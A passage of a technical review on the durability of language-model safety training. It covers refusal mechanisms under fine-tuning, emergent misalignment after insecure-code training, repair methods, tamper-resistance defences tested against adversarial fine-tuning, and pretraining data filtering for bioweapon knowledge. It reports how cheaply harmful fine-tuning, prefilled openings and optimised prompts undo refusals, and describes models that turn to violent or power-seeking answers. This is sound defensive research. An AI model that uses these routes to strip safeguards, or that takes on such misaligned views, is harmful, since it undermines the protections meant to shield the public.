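where g is the gradient of the log-probability of the refusal with respect to those weights. The largest eigenvalue of F gives the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction, which they call sharpness. After 100 harmless examples, the sharpness for refusals rose 11.2-fold in a part of the final layer. In a comparison model trained to answer science questions, the sharpness for correct answers rose only 1.2-fold.

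They then decoded the model's intermediate states as if each were its final output. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal still grew through the later layers, but a signal for compliance overtook it. This is fairly good evidence that the fine-tuning had not erased the refusal signal.

Two other results are weaker than they look. The researchers restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing by copying its final-layer activation into the fine-tuned model. But that activation almost completely determines the next-token probabilities, so copying it nearly amounts to copying the answer. When they started the fine-tuned model's responses with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", harmful answers fell from 86% to 35% in one version and from 60% to 2% in another. Qi and colleagues had already found that such openings make base models refuse too, so the drop does not show that any safety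 training survived.

Retraining on safety examples is more informative. Ten examples brought harmful answers back to 0% after the 100-example runs, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example runs. Recovery from so few examples is consistent with the model having kept most of what it needed to refuse. A useful control would be to train the base model on the same ten examples, since it might also learn to refuse from very few.

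Ponkshe and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute that safety is a separable component. In five Llama and Qwen models, they found that safety was heavily entangled with the directions the models use for general learning. If they are right, developers will find it hard to keep ordinary training from affecting refusals, even if they know which directions are involved in safety.

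### Elasticity: the argument from compression

A more ambitious theory is that fine-tuned models have a built-in tendency to return to their pretrained behaviour. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They define a model as elastic if a simple operation, using far less data than the alignment training did, brings it back close to its state before alignment.

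They treat language modelling as data compression. A model that assigns probability p to the next token can encode that token in −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three. The average number of bits per token is the training loss in different units. Training a model to predict a dataset is therefore the same as training it to compress that dataset.

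To simplify the mathematics, Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a tree of zeros and ones, in which every path is a possible response with a probability. They assume that a model can learn the tree only down to a certain depth, which increases with model size. They consider three datasets: D₁ for pretraining, D₂ for alignment, and D₃ for a small amount of later training. The model compresses all three together, weighting each in proportion to its size.

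The theorem concerns what happens to the fit on D₁ and D₂ as D₃ grows:

dγ₂/dl = Θ( k · dγ₁/dl ), with k = |D₁|/|D₂| ≫ 1 and l = |D₃|/|D₂| ≪ 1

γ₁ and γ₂ are normalised compression rates for the pretraining and alignment data, and Ji and colleagues read a rise in either as a loss of fit. Θ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor that does not grow with k. The theorem also states that both derivatives are positive, so the model gets worse on both datasets, but it gets worse on the alignment data about k times as fast.

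Suppose there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, and some later training raises the model's loss on pretraining text by 0.0001 bits per token. If the constant is about 1, the loss on alignment data rises by about 0.1 bits per token. Over a 100-token passage of pretraining text, the increase adds up to 0.01 bits, which makes the passage 0.7% less probable. Over an aligned response of the same length, it adds up to about 10 bits, which makes the response about 1,000 times less probable.

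Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the stiffer spring stretches less. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, and the shift in the model's predictions corresponds to stretch.

### Problems with the theorem

The theorem assumes that the three datasets are independent and that response frequencies in all of them follow the same Pareto distribution, which is heavy-tailed, with a few very common responses. Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as the main limitation of their theory. Independence is also doubtful, because pretraining text contains many refusals.

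Joint compression is a larger departure from practice. Developers train on these datasets one after another, and the most recent data has far more influence than its size would suggest, which is why a few thousand examples can turn a base model into an assistant. In a single mixture with a ratio of 1,000 to 1, the alignment data would supply about 0.1% of the weight, and the model would hardly be aligned even before further training. The theorem also leaves out the learning rate and the number of training steps, which developers can change.

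The proof also appears to contain an error. Before D₃ arrives, the model is by assumption the best possible fit to D₁ and D₂ combined. At a minimum, a very small change leaves the total unchanged to first order. So with a ratio of 1,000,

1,000 × (change in bits per token on D₁) + (change in bits per token on D₂) = 0

The factor of 1,000 still holds, even without the Pareto assumption. But the changes in fit on the two datasets must have opposite signs, so the fit cannot get worse on both. The proof reaches its conclusion by dropping a term as large as the result. With that term restored, the paper's assumptions imply that a little unrelated data slightly improves the fit on the alignment data, because it dilutes the pretraining data. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect refusals to weaken, and the case for elasticity depends on the experiments.

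### The resistance and rebound experiments

Ji and colleagues use "resistance" for a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. To test for it, they split a fine-tuning dataset into thirds, saved a checkpoint after training on each, and collected responses from the checkpoints. They then trained an earlier checkpoint on a later one's responses, and the later checkpoint on the earlier one's. If models resist alignment, training the later checkpoint back towards the earlier behaviour should be easier and produce a lower training loss.

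The loss was lower when training backwards than forwards in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of checkpoints. For Llama-2-7B on general instructions, the loss was 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards. On safety data, the same model's losses were much closer, at 0.273 and 0.281. Six of the nine gaps on safety data were below 0.01, and the smallest gap on any dataset was 0.0002. The consistent direction is hard to dismiss as chance, but the paper gives no error bars for these figures.

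The loss on another model's text also depends partly on how predictable that text is. If the earlier checkpoint wrote more predictable responses, any model would learn them more easily and reach a lower loss, whether or not it was resisting anything. The experiment would be stronger if it subtracted each checkpoint's loss on its own responses.

The second experiment tested "rebound", the claim that a more thoroughly aligned model reverts faster. The researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They ran a parallel test with positive and negative film reviews. Models with more safe training started safer but deteriorated faster under the unsafe training and ended up less safe than the others. In each case the decline was steep at first and then levelled off.

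The effect grew with model size across Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It also grew as pretraining increased from 2 to 3 trillion tokens across checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model. In the film review task, the researchers also saw the pattern with DPO and with a 72-billion-parameter model.

Ordinary training would produce part of this effect without any elasticity. A model that assigns unsafe answers a very low probability gets larger updates from each unsafe example, so it changes quickly at first and more slowly later. The strangest finding is that the curves cross, meaning the models that started out safest become less safe than the others. If the models behaved like springs returning to rest, they would all end up in the same place.

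The second round of training also directly opposed the first. When the team reversed the order, training on negative reviews first and positive ones second, they saw the same pattern. This suggests models readily follow their most recent training in either direction. To show that models tend to revert to their pretrained behaviour, researchers would have to use later data that favours neither side.

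Guo and colleagues' harmless data comes closer to that, and it only partly supports rebound, because more safety training did not always make the fall worse. They gave some models extra safety training before the harmless fine-tuning. In all four combinations of model and dataset, models with 256 extra safety examples ended up giving more harmful answers than models with none. But models with about 10,000 extra examples gave fewer harmful answers than those with 256 in all four combinations, and fewer than those with none in three.

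In the Alignment Forum discussion *Will AI systems drift into misalignment*, one participant argues that a return to pretrained behaviour is what to expect when something breaks the fine-tuning. Most of what a chat model does comes from pretraining, so almost any damage to the later training exposes the earlier behaviour. This explanation is simpler than elasticity, needs no restoring force, and fits the experiments about as well.

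### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can affect more than refusals. In 2025 Betley and others trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that its answers to unrelated questions then contained violent or power-seeking views, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Many people took it as a sign that a model's good behaviour is extremely fragile.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then looked for it in 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, using two random seeds for each. The models then completed 240 neutral sentences, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Comparing the two versions of each model separates the effect of insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general.

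Only two of the 12 models developed broad misalignment in both runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 and 4.4 points worse after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, and Qwen3-235B scored 1.0 and 1.2 points worse. Three others showed it in only one run.

Misalignment also tended to appear late in training. In the seven runs where it occurred, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. Stopping there would have kept at least 90% of the task performance in five of the runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two. For GPT-4o, where the researchers could not save checkpoints, a much lower learning rate removed about three quarters of the misalignment with little loss of task performance.

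A developer can usually avoid this outcome if they test for it during training. A checkpoint with no statistically significant effect could still have a small one. The two consistent cases were the largest chat models in the set, and susceptibility rose with size (r = 0.67), so the low overall rate is less reassuring for frontier models.

Models that began with better alignment scores deteriorated more (correlation −0.60), and the relationship persisted after the researchers controlled for model size. This resembles rebound, although Schreiber and Goldstein caution that it may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. Two of the three partial cases were base models. They had no safety training to lose, so a return to pretrained behaviour cannot explain why they became more misaligned.

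Stopping early may not protect refusals either. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found the most harmful answers near the beginning of training, and Guo and colleagues saw refusals collapse after training on 100 examples. A checkpoint that avoids emergent misalignment could still have weak refusals, so developers need to test for both.

### Repairing refusals after fine-tuning

If fine-tuning leaves most of the refusal mechanism in place, a developer should be able to strengthen it again without retraining. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, did this by taking the refusal direction from the starting chat model and building it into the fine-tuned one. They changed weight matrices in one layer according to

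W′ = W + α · r · rᵀ · Π · W

W is the original matrix, r is the refusal direction and α sets the strength of the change. Π keeps only the part of the layer's output that is most active when the model responds to harmful prompts. If the layer would normally produce h, it now produces h + α(rᵀΠh)r. The added push towards refusal should therefore be strong for harmful prompts and weak for others.

For each model, the table shows the share of harmful requests in its own field that succeeded and the change in its refusal rate on 1,000 ordinary instructions.

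| Fine-tuned model | Harmful requests, before repair | After repair | Change in false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medical | 28.8% | 11.6% | +0.2 points |
| Llama-2, law | 17.0% | 6.5% | −0.8 points |
| Llama-2, finance | 8.5% | 7.1% | +0.1 points |
| Gemma-2, medical | 20.0% | 5.4% | +0.3 points |
| Gemma-2, finance | 71.8% | 7.0% | +1.3 points |

Accuracy on each field's own tasks changed by about three points or less, but the repaired Gemma finance model lost five points on a general reading test.

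These are large gains for such a simple change, and they are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning destroys safety training. However, the team adjusted the settings separately for each model. The three Llama models already refused every plain harmful request in a general benchmark, so there was nothing to restore there. The test of false refusals also used ordinary instructions, not harmless requests that sound dangerous.

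The team also found that the starting model's refusal direction worked better than the fine-tuned model's own. In the medical Llama model, the refusal signal at the repaired layer had fallen by about a quarter, almost entirely because of changes in earlier layers rather than in that layer's own weights. Guo and colleagues located the damage at the end of the network, so where it occurs may depend on the model or the kind of training.

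Han and Takahashi tested a similar repair on other people's published fine-tunes. They extracted one direction from each starting model and applied it to the whole family. In the Llama family, average safety rose by 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 points the models had lost, with little change in false refusals or general ability. In the Qwen family, safety also rose above the starting model's level, but the trade-off with false refusals and general ability was sharper.

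This kind of repair helps an organisation that wants its model to refuse. It does much less to constrain someone who has the weights and wants the model to comply, since that person can skip the repair or train the model again. Han and Takahashi do not claim that their patch would withstand deliberate removal.

### What a sound before-and-after test includes

The test should compare the fine-tuned model with the exact chat model the developer started from. Both should get the same requests, system prompt and sampling settings, because changing any of these can alter refusals by itself. The fine-tuning also has to be realistic. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing the training settings by how well the model learns its new task, as a practitioner would. Testing several checkpoints shows whether the deployed one is typical or whether safety was briefly much worse during training.

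Someone has to read the model's answers, because automated safety judges can mislabel them. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a Qwen model on multiple-choice questions, it began answering safety questions with single letters. Llama Guard, an automated safety judge, marked many of these answers as unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone do harm. The researchers caught the problem by checking examples by hand and measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns text a low probability.

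A test should use more than one benchmark and more than one judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues combined 1,840 questions from four benchmarks and found that a judge of harmful content and a judge of refusals could lead to different conclusions. The test should also cover the model's own field and every language its users speak. It should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, or a model that refuses everything will get the best score. Results for each benchmark should appear separately, since an average can hide a gain on one and a loss on another.

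Small tests can't detect small changes. If harmful answers rise from 5% to 10% on 100 requests, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, so the rise could easily be chance. With 1,840 requests, the standard error is about 0.9 points, and the same rise would be clear. Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds also matters, because three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models would have looked safe or misaligned depending on the run.

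Researchers need a control to identify a cause. Schreiber and Goldstein, for example, trained secure-code models alongside the insecure ones. Giving the base model the same further training would help show whether a recovered refusal is left over from safety training or newly learned.

A developer who wants to know how durable a model's refusals are should also continue training it in measured steps and record when the refusals fail. The result applies only to the data, method and amount of training tested. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model that passed after training on 100 examples with LoRA gave harmful answers 45% of the time after 5,000.

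## Strengthening restrictions by changing the safety training

A developer whose chat model stops refusing harmful requests too easily can keep the base model and change only the post-training. These changes range in effort from adding a few hundred examples to simulating an attacker during training. Several make the model refuse more reliably when it receives unusual inputs or after ordinary fine-tuning. But when independent researchers fine-tuned such models on harmful data without tight limits on the fine-tuning, they could still get harmful answers from every model.

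### Teaching a model to recover from a bad start

To fill the gap in standard safety data, Qi and colleagues built 256 examples of recovery from a harmful start, each from a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further to minimise

α · E[ −log π(r | x, h≤k) ] + (1 − α) · E[ −log π(y′ | x′) ]

Here h≤k is the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The loss covers only the refusal, so the model learns to stop after a harmful opening without learning to write one. The second term uses ordinary requests x′ and the original model's own answers y′ to preserve the model's other behaviour. The safety weight α was 0.2.

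| Test | Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer begun with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Begun with 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Begun with 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Begun with 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Machine-optimised prompts, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Machine-optimised prompts, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
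| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The harmful openings in the test were all shorter than the longest ones in training, so the first four rows don't show what happens deeper into an answer. The other rows are stronger evidence, because training included neither optimised prompts nor unusual sampling settings. But optimised prompts still worked almost one time in five.

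The model remained about as useful. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to ordinary instructions, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. AlpacaEval does not measure whether the model began refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the model also refused harmful requests more reliably than the original model did. Fine-tuning on harmful data still broke its refusals, though in several cases the damage was smaller than in the original model.

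*SafeSteer*, by Li, An and colleagues (2026), needs even less data, using only 100 harmful prompts and no prepared answers. The researchers add the refusal direction to a chat model's activations to create a "teacher" that refuses everything, including harmless requests. They pick out the 50 tokens that the added direction promotes most consistently, then train the original model towards the teacher's probabilities for those tokens alone. On Qwen3-4B, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 2.9% to 0.9%, and the average capability score fell from 71.7 to 71.4. On Llama-3-8B, compliance fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%. Because the teacher refuses everything, the trained model may also refuse harmless requests, but none of the 12 benchmarks tests for this. Adjusting the probabilities of only 50 tokens, chosen because they signal refusal, also seems likely to produce a shallow change.

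### Limiting movement on the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues also looked at what happens when someone fine-tunes Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The predictions for the first few tokens changed most, and harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The team therefore designed a fine-tuning loss that holds those early predictions in place:

−Σ_t (2/β_t) · log σ( β_t · log( π(y_t) / π_chat(y_t) ) )

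π(y_t) is the probability that the model being tuned gives to token t of the training answer, π_chat(y_t) is the probability under the chat model it started from, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The gradient is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, except that each token's push is multiplied by

w_t = 2 / ( 1 + (π(y_t) / π_chat(y_t))^β_t )

At the start of training, the two probabilities are equal and w_t is 1. As a token becomes more likely than it was at the start, training pushes its probability up less, and a larger β_t makes this happen sooner. The researchers set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is ten times as likely as it was at the start, the push is 48% of its normal strength in the first position, 2% in positions two to five, and 89% in later positions.

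Each cell below gives the result with the ordinary loss, then with the constrained loss.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2, harmful answers | Llama-2, task score | Gemma, harmful answers | Gemma, task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% / 4.6% | – | 81.6% / 1.9% | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% / 3.2% | 51.7 / 50.1 | 2.0% / 2.4% | 51.5 / 51.9 |
| Database queries | 15.4% / 3.2% | 99.1 / 98.5 | 2.8% / 2.4% | 99.2 / 98.6 |
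| School mathematics | 3.3% / 2.0% | 41.7 / 37.4 | 2.9% / 1.7% | 63.3 / 63.6 |

For Llama, the constraint prevented most of the damage to safety and barely reduced the gains from fine-tuning, except in mathematics, where it removed about a quarter of the gain (the model's starting score was 25.5). Fine-tuning on the harmless datasets hardly reduced Gemma's safety, so the constraint had almost nothing to prevent there. These experiments did not cover wrongful refusals either.

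The protection works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning uses this loss. A company that sells fine-tuning of a hosted model can use it for every customer. Someone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary loss instead, so open-weight models need resistance built into the weights before release.

### Rewarding safe reasoning

SAVeR², the method that Sun and colleagues developed for reasoning models, uses reinforcement learning. After a short round of SFT on 100 prompts, the model answers harmful requests and earns

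R = R_reasoning + α₁ · R_harmless + α₂ · R_consistent + α₃ · R_useful

The four terms, each weighted 1 by default, reward explicit assessment of the request in the reasoning, the absence of harmful content in both reasoning and answer, agreement between the two, and refusals that offer constructive advice. Sun and colleagues call these rewards verifiable, but GPT-4o assigns the scores, using guidelines that another language model wrote for each prompt. The safety rewards are therefore closer to the learned rewards of RLHF than to the automatic checks of RLVR, and a model could likewise exploit their errors.

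Safety training can also make a model worse at mathematics or code. To limit this, SAVeR² trains on reasoning problems at the same time and compares the two gradients, g_s for safety and g_r for reasoning. If they conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

g̃_s = g_s − ( min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖² ) · g_r

For instance, if g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−3, 4), the corrected safety gradient is (0, 4), which no longer opposes the reasoning gradient and keeps 80% of the original length. The guarantee is exact only for infinitesimally small steps, and Sun and colleagues' bound on the total loss of reasoning ability grows with the number and size of the steps.

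On a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the average safety score over eight measures rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while average general ability fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. The score on one programming benchmark fell more, from 39.8% to 33.7%. Removing the gradient correction lowered that score by another 1.2 points and a mathematics score by 2.5.

Wrongful refusals were a bigger drawback. The researchers could reduce them by training on harmless requests that sound dangerous and rewarding the model for recognising them as harmless and answering them.

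| 7B model | Safe responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.7% | 4.7% |
| SAVeR² without the harmless requests | 99.0% | 47.7% |
| SAVeR² with them | 96.1% | 22.3% |

The headline scores for safety and general ability match the version in the middle row, which refused almost half of the harmless test requests. A developer would be more likely to deploy the version in the last row, which still refused more than a fifth of those requests.

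The method also works on the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, where a score for safe reasoning rose from 38.0 to 73.0 and accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. That run took 500 steps on 1,024 processors, compared with at most 160 steps on eight processors for the small models. The main experiments do not train the finished models any further, so they measure safety at release but do not test whether it would survive further training.

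### Changing the internal representations

The methods so far train on what the model writes. Circuit breaking instead trains the activations inside the network. As O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Deep Ignorance*, the training has two aims. On harmless text, the new activations should stay close to the old ones. On harmful text, they should be at right angles to the old ones:

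harmless text: h′(x) ≈ h(x)  harmful text: h′(x) · h(x) ≈ 0

Here h(x) and h′(x) are the activations before and after training. The training is meant to scramble the processing of harmful material so that later layers can't use it. It uses LoRA at several layers.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) also works on activations, but it treats them as something an opponent can disturb:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of L(θ, δ) ]

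For each example, the procedure first finds a limited change δ to the activations that makes the unwanted behaviour as likely as possible. It then updates the weights θ to lower the loss L on safe behaviour with δ applied. This trains the model to behave safely even when its activations have been altered to favour harmful behaviour.

O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, alone and combined with LAT, to a 6.9-billion-parameter model to suppress knowledge related to biological weapons. Both versions lowered scores on questions testing that knowledge and had only minor effects on general ability. They also largely stopped the model from answering such questions when the prompt contained the answer. But fine-tuning the models on harmless Wikipedia text quickly removed the protection.

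These were not full chat models, and the tests measured knowledge rather than refusal. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested refusal directly in *TamperBench*. They fine-tuned or otherwise modified 21 open-weight models in nine ways and scored the answers with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 for a refusal or useless answer to 1 for a full and convincing harmful one. For each method, they searched for the settings that most damaged safety without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10%.

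The set included versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with circuit breaking and with LAT, but neither defence substantially reduced harmfulness after modification. CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, did somewhat better. After harmless fine-tuning, its average harmfulness score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary chat model, with no loss on MMLU-Pro. After deliberately harmful modification, both averaged 0.85. The usefulness tests in both studies mostly resemble exams, so they do not measure how often models with these defences refuse harmless requests.

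### Training against simulated tampering

TAR (tampering attack resistance) brings the expected attack into the training itself. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, describe its two stages. To restrict dangerous knowledge, the developer first pushes the model's representations of that material towards random vectors while preserving its performance on other text. The developer then strengthens this safeguard by meta-learning, which means training a model for how it will behave after further training. In outline the objective is

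minimise over θ: E_a[ L_safe( a(θ) ) ] + λ · L_retain(θ)

Here a(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated round of fine-tuning a. L_safe measures how well the safeguard works with those weights, and L_retain measures how much the model's ordinary abilities have declined. The method takes a lot of compute because every update requires simulated fine-tuning runs.

Tamirisa and colleagues first claimed that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, after testing it against 28 simulated adversaries. The abstract of the published version (2025) claims resistance to "hundreds of steps". TAR's strongest results concern dangerous knowledge, and Qi, Wei and colleagues note that the original paper reported only a marginal benefit for refusals.

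Hossain and colleagues found that TAR greatly lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score, even before any tampering. The released TAR model scored about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the same chat model without TAR. About 0.08 of the loss came from not following the requested answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. The worst harmfulness score after modification was 0.12 lower with TAR. Some of that reduction may reflect a weaker model giving poorer answers in general, since StrongREJECT also scores how specific and convincing an answer is.

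SEAM, a method from 2025, tries to make a model destroy itself under harmful training. One training step on harmful data, with learning rate η, changes the loss on harmless data by about

−η · (g_harmful · g_harmless)

where the two g's are the gradients on each kind of data. SEAM trains the model so that these gradients point in opposing directions, which makes the expression positive. Each step towards harmful answers should then also damage the model's general ability. SAVeR² removes conflicts between gradients, whereas SEAM creates one deliberately.

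The approach works only if an attacker cannot find settings that avoid the damage. Hossain and colleagues tested this for SDD (self-degraded defence), a method with a similar aim. For both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, they found settings that kept general ability within the 10% limit and brought average harmfulness to within 0.04 of the undefended model's.

### How the defences fare in independent tests

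Small changes to an experiment can reverse its result. Qi, Wei and colleagues reran the original tests of representation noising, which trains a model to turn its representations of harmful material into noise. They used the same released model, code and settings, but shuffled the order of the fine-tuning data and repeated each run five times. At two of the learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as an ordinary Llama-2 chat model. The original result was one possible outcome, but an attacker who gets it can try again. If each attempt has a one-in-five chance of working, ten attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success. They found the same problem with TAR.

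O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparisons, calling it computationally intensive and delicate. They cited two earlier evaluations in which models trained with TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, produced less fluent text and lost unrelated abilities. They also considered circuit breaking with LAT similar to TAR, but with a different model of the attacker. Summarizing the field, they wrote that post-training safeguards had difficulty withstanding more than a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning, and that several hundred steps or fewer consistently undid them.

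More recent work has not raised that figure. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts the best resistance found by outside testers at around several hundred steps, although papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands of training examples or more. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why such defences erode as training continues. Hossain and colleagues did not count the steps to failure, but they got all 21 of their models, including the five with special defences, to score above 0.74 while preserving most of the models' ability. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to modify as those with 8 billion.

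Hossain and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models after the same harmful training. The chat versions of Qwen3 ended up slightly less harmful than the base models, while those in the Llama 3 family ended up slightly more harmful, apparently because they wrote better answers. Ordinary post-training therefore seems to do little to stop someone who is determined to remove a model's restrictions.

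The defences worked better against a weaker attack. Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 steps with data that was only 2% harmful, then tuned the settings of two defences against that attack. Booster, which is designed to reduce the effect of harmful updates, cut the harmfulness score after fine-tuning from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 for Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 0.39 to 0.22. When the researchers lifted the limits, every combination of model and defence scored at least 0.82. Such defences may still help a fine-tuning service whose customers' data contains a few harmful examples.

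Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can only hope to make the process burdensome, and it is unclear whether they can make it burdensome enough. O'Brien and colleagues' longest fine-tuning runs, 10,000 steps on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. At a rental price of $3 an hour per processor, such a run would cost about $100, and 300 steps would cost about $3. Suitable training data may be harder to get than computing time, but Casper and colleagues say it is not known how much of an obstacle that is.

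### How to state a durability claim

Qi, Wei and colleagues compare safeguards to the ratings of household safes. A TL-15 rating means the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. A claim that a model is "tamper-resistant", without such limits, is much harder to test.

A useful claim describes the attacker's data, including how many examples there were, what share were harmful, and how closely they matched the behaviour being tested. It also gives the number of steps and the batch size, which is the number of examples processed in each step. In the earlier studies of dangerous biological knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues list, the longest run lasted 3,000 steps with one example per step. Another run had only 500 steps but used batches of up to 128, so it could have processed about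 20 times as many examples. Reporting computing time and cost makes such runs easier to compare.

The testers should also report which settings they tried, how many times they repeated each run, and whether their figure is the average or the worst result. The average may be the right figure for a company worried about accidental damage, but the worst result matters more when an open-weight model could be deliberately misused, because an attacker can make many attempts and share the most successful one.

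Evaluations should report the attacked model's general ability separately. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B without their 10% limit, its MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18% under one kind of fine-tuning. A model in that state may agree to harmful requests but give little practical help. Evaluations should also report the defended model's ability before the attack, because a model kept within 10% of TAR's 0.18 is much less able than one kept within 10% of 0.45.

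Finally, the claim has to state which kinds of modification it covers. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that tests of fine-tuning alone are too narrow, since people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources than fine-tuning takes.

For Booster, a properly limited claim might read: "After at most 64 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on data that was 2% harmful, the defended Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 on StrongREJECT under the most damaging settings an automated search found, compared with 0.56 for the undefended model. Without those limits on steps and data, it scored at least 0.82." The developer would still need to add the batch size, the computing time and how much general ability the model retained.

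## Strengthening restrictions by changing the pretraining

Safety fine-tuning leaves most of a base model's knowledge in place, so anyone who undoes the fine-tuning regains access to it. A developer who controls the pretraining can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by leaving text about it out of the training data. Someone could still make such a model comply with dangerous requests, but its answers would be much less useful. In experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, this protection lasted far longer under fine-tuning than post-training safeguards did. However, putting the knowledge back still takes little computing, and leaving text out does much less for behaviors such as refusing.

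### Filtering out a subject

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the data. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructional and specialised material. They aimed to remove knowledge related to biological weapons.

The filter had two stages. A language model first extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics, and a simple text search flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. The other 91.58% of pretraining documents went straight into the training set. A small classifier then checked the flagged documents, and those it classified as harmless went back into the training set. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

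The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in the final stage. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Both filters therefore removed a good deal of harmless biology.

The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice exam on facts that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. A model can score 46% on it by always choosing the longest answer, so the team removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The team also made a version that hides the options and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. The filtered models showed no apparent loss in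 general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic similarly filtered pretraining data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to a random baseline and preserved useful capabilities. This effect is much weaker than a reduction to chance-level performance, so results from one filter and one test don't carry over to others.

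### How much fine-tuning the filter withstood

Filtering and circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, performed about equally well before any tampering. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text, which undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about the removed subject. They also trained the filtered models on the 24,453 documents themselves, in two passes totaling 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards.

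Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run costs about $50, less than the earlier estimate of $100, because they interpret the 17 hours as the total for four runs. O'Brien's team also point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect data to be the larger obstacle, because WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create.

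The experiment has other limits. WMDP-Bio tests factual recall, but real misuse would also take practical skill and planning. The team stopped pretraining once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the standard exam. A trick alone can score 46%, so the unfiltered model had learned only a modest amount that filtering could prevent. A larger model might learn more from the same few documents that a filter misses, which Casper and colleagues list as an open problem.

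### When the information is in the prompt

A model pretrained on data filtered to remove a subject can still use text about that subject when a user or a search tool supplies it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

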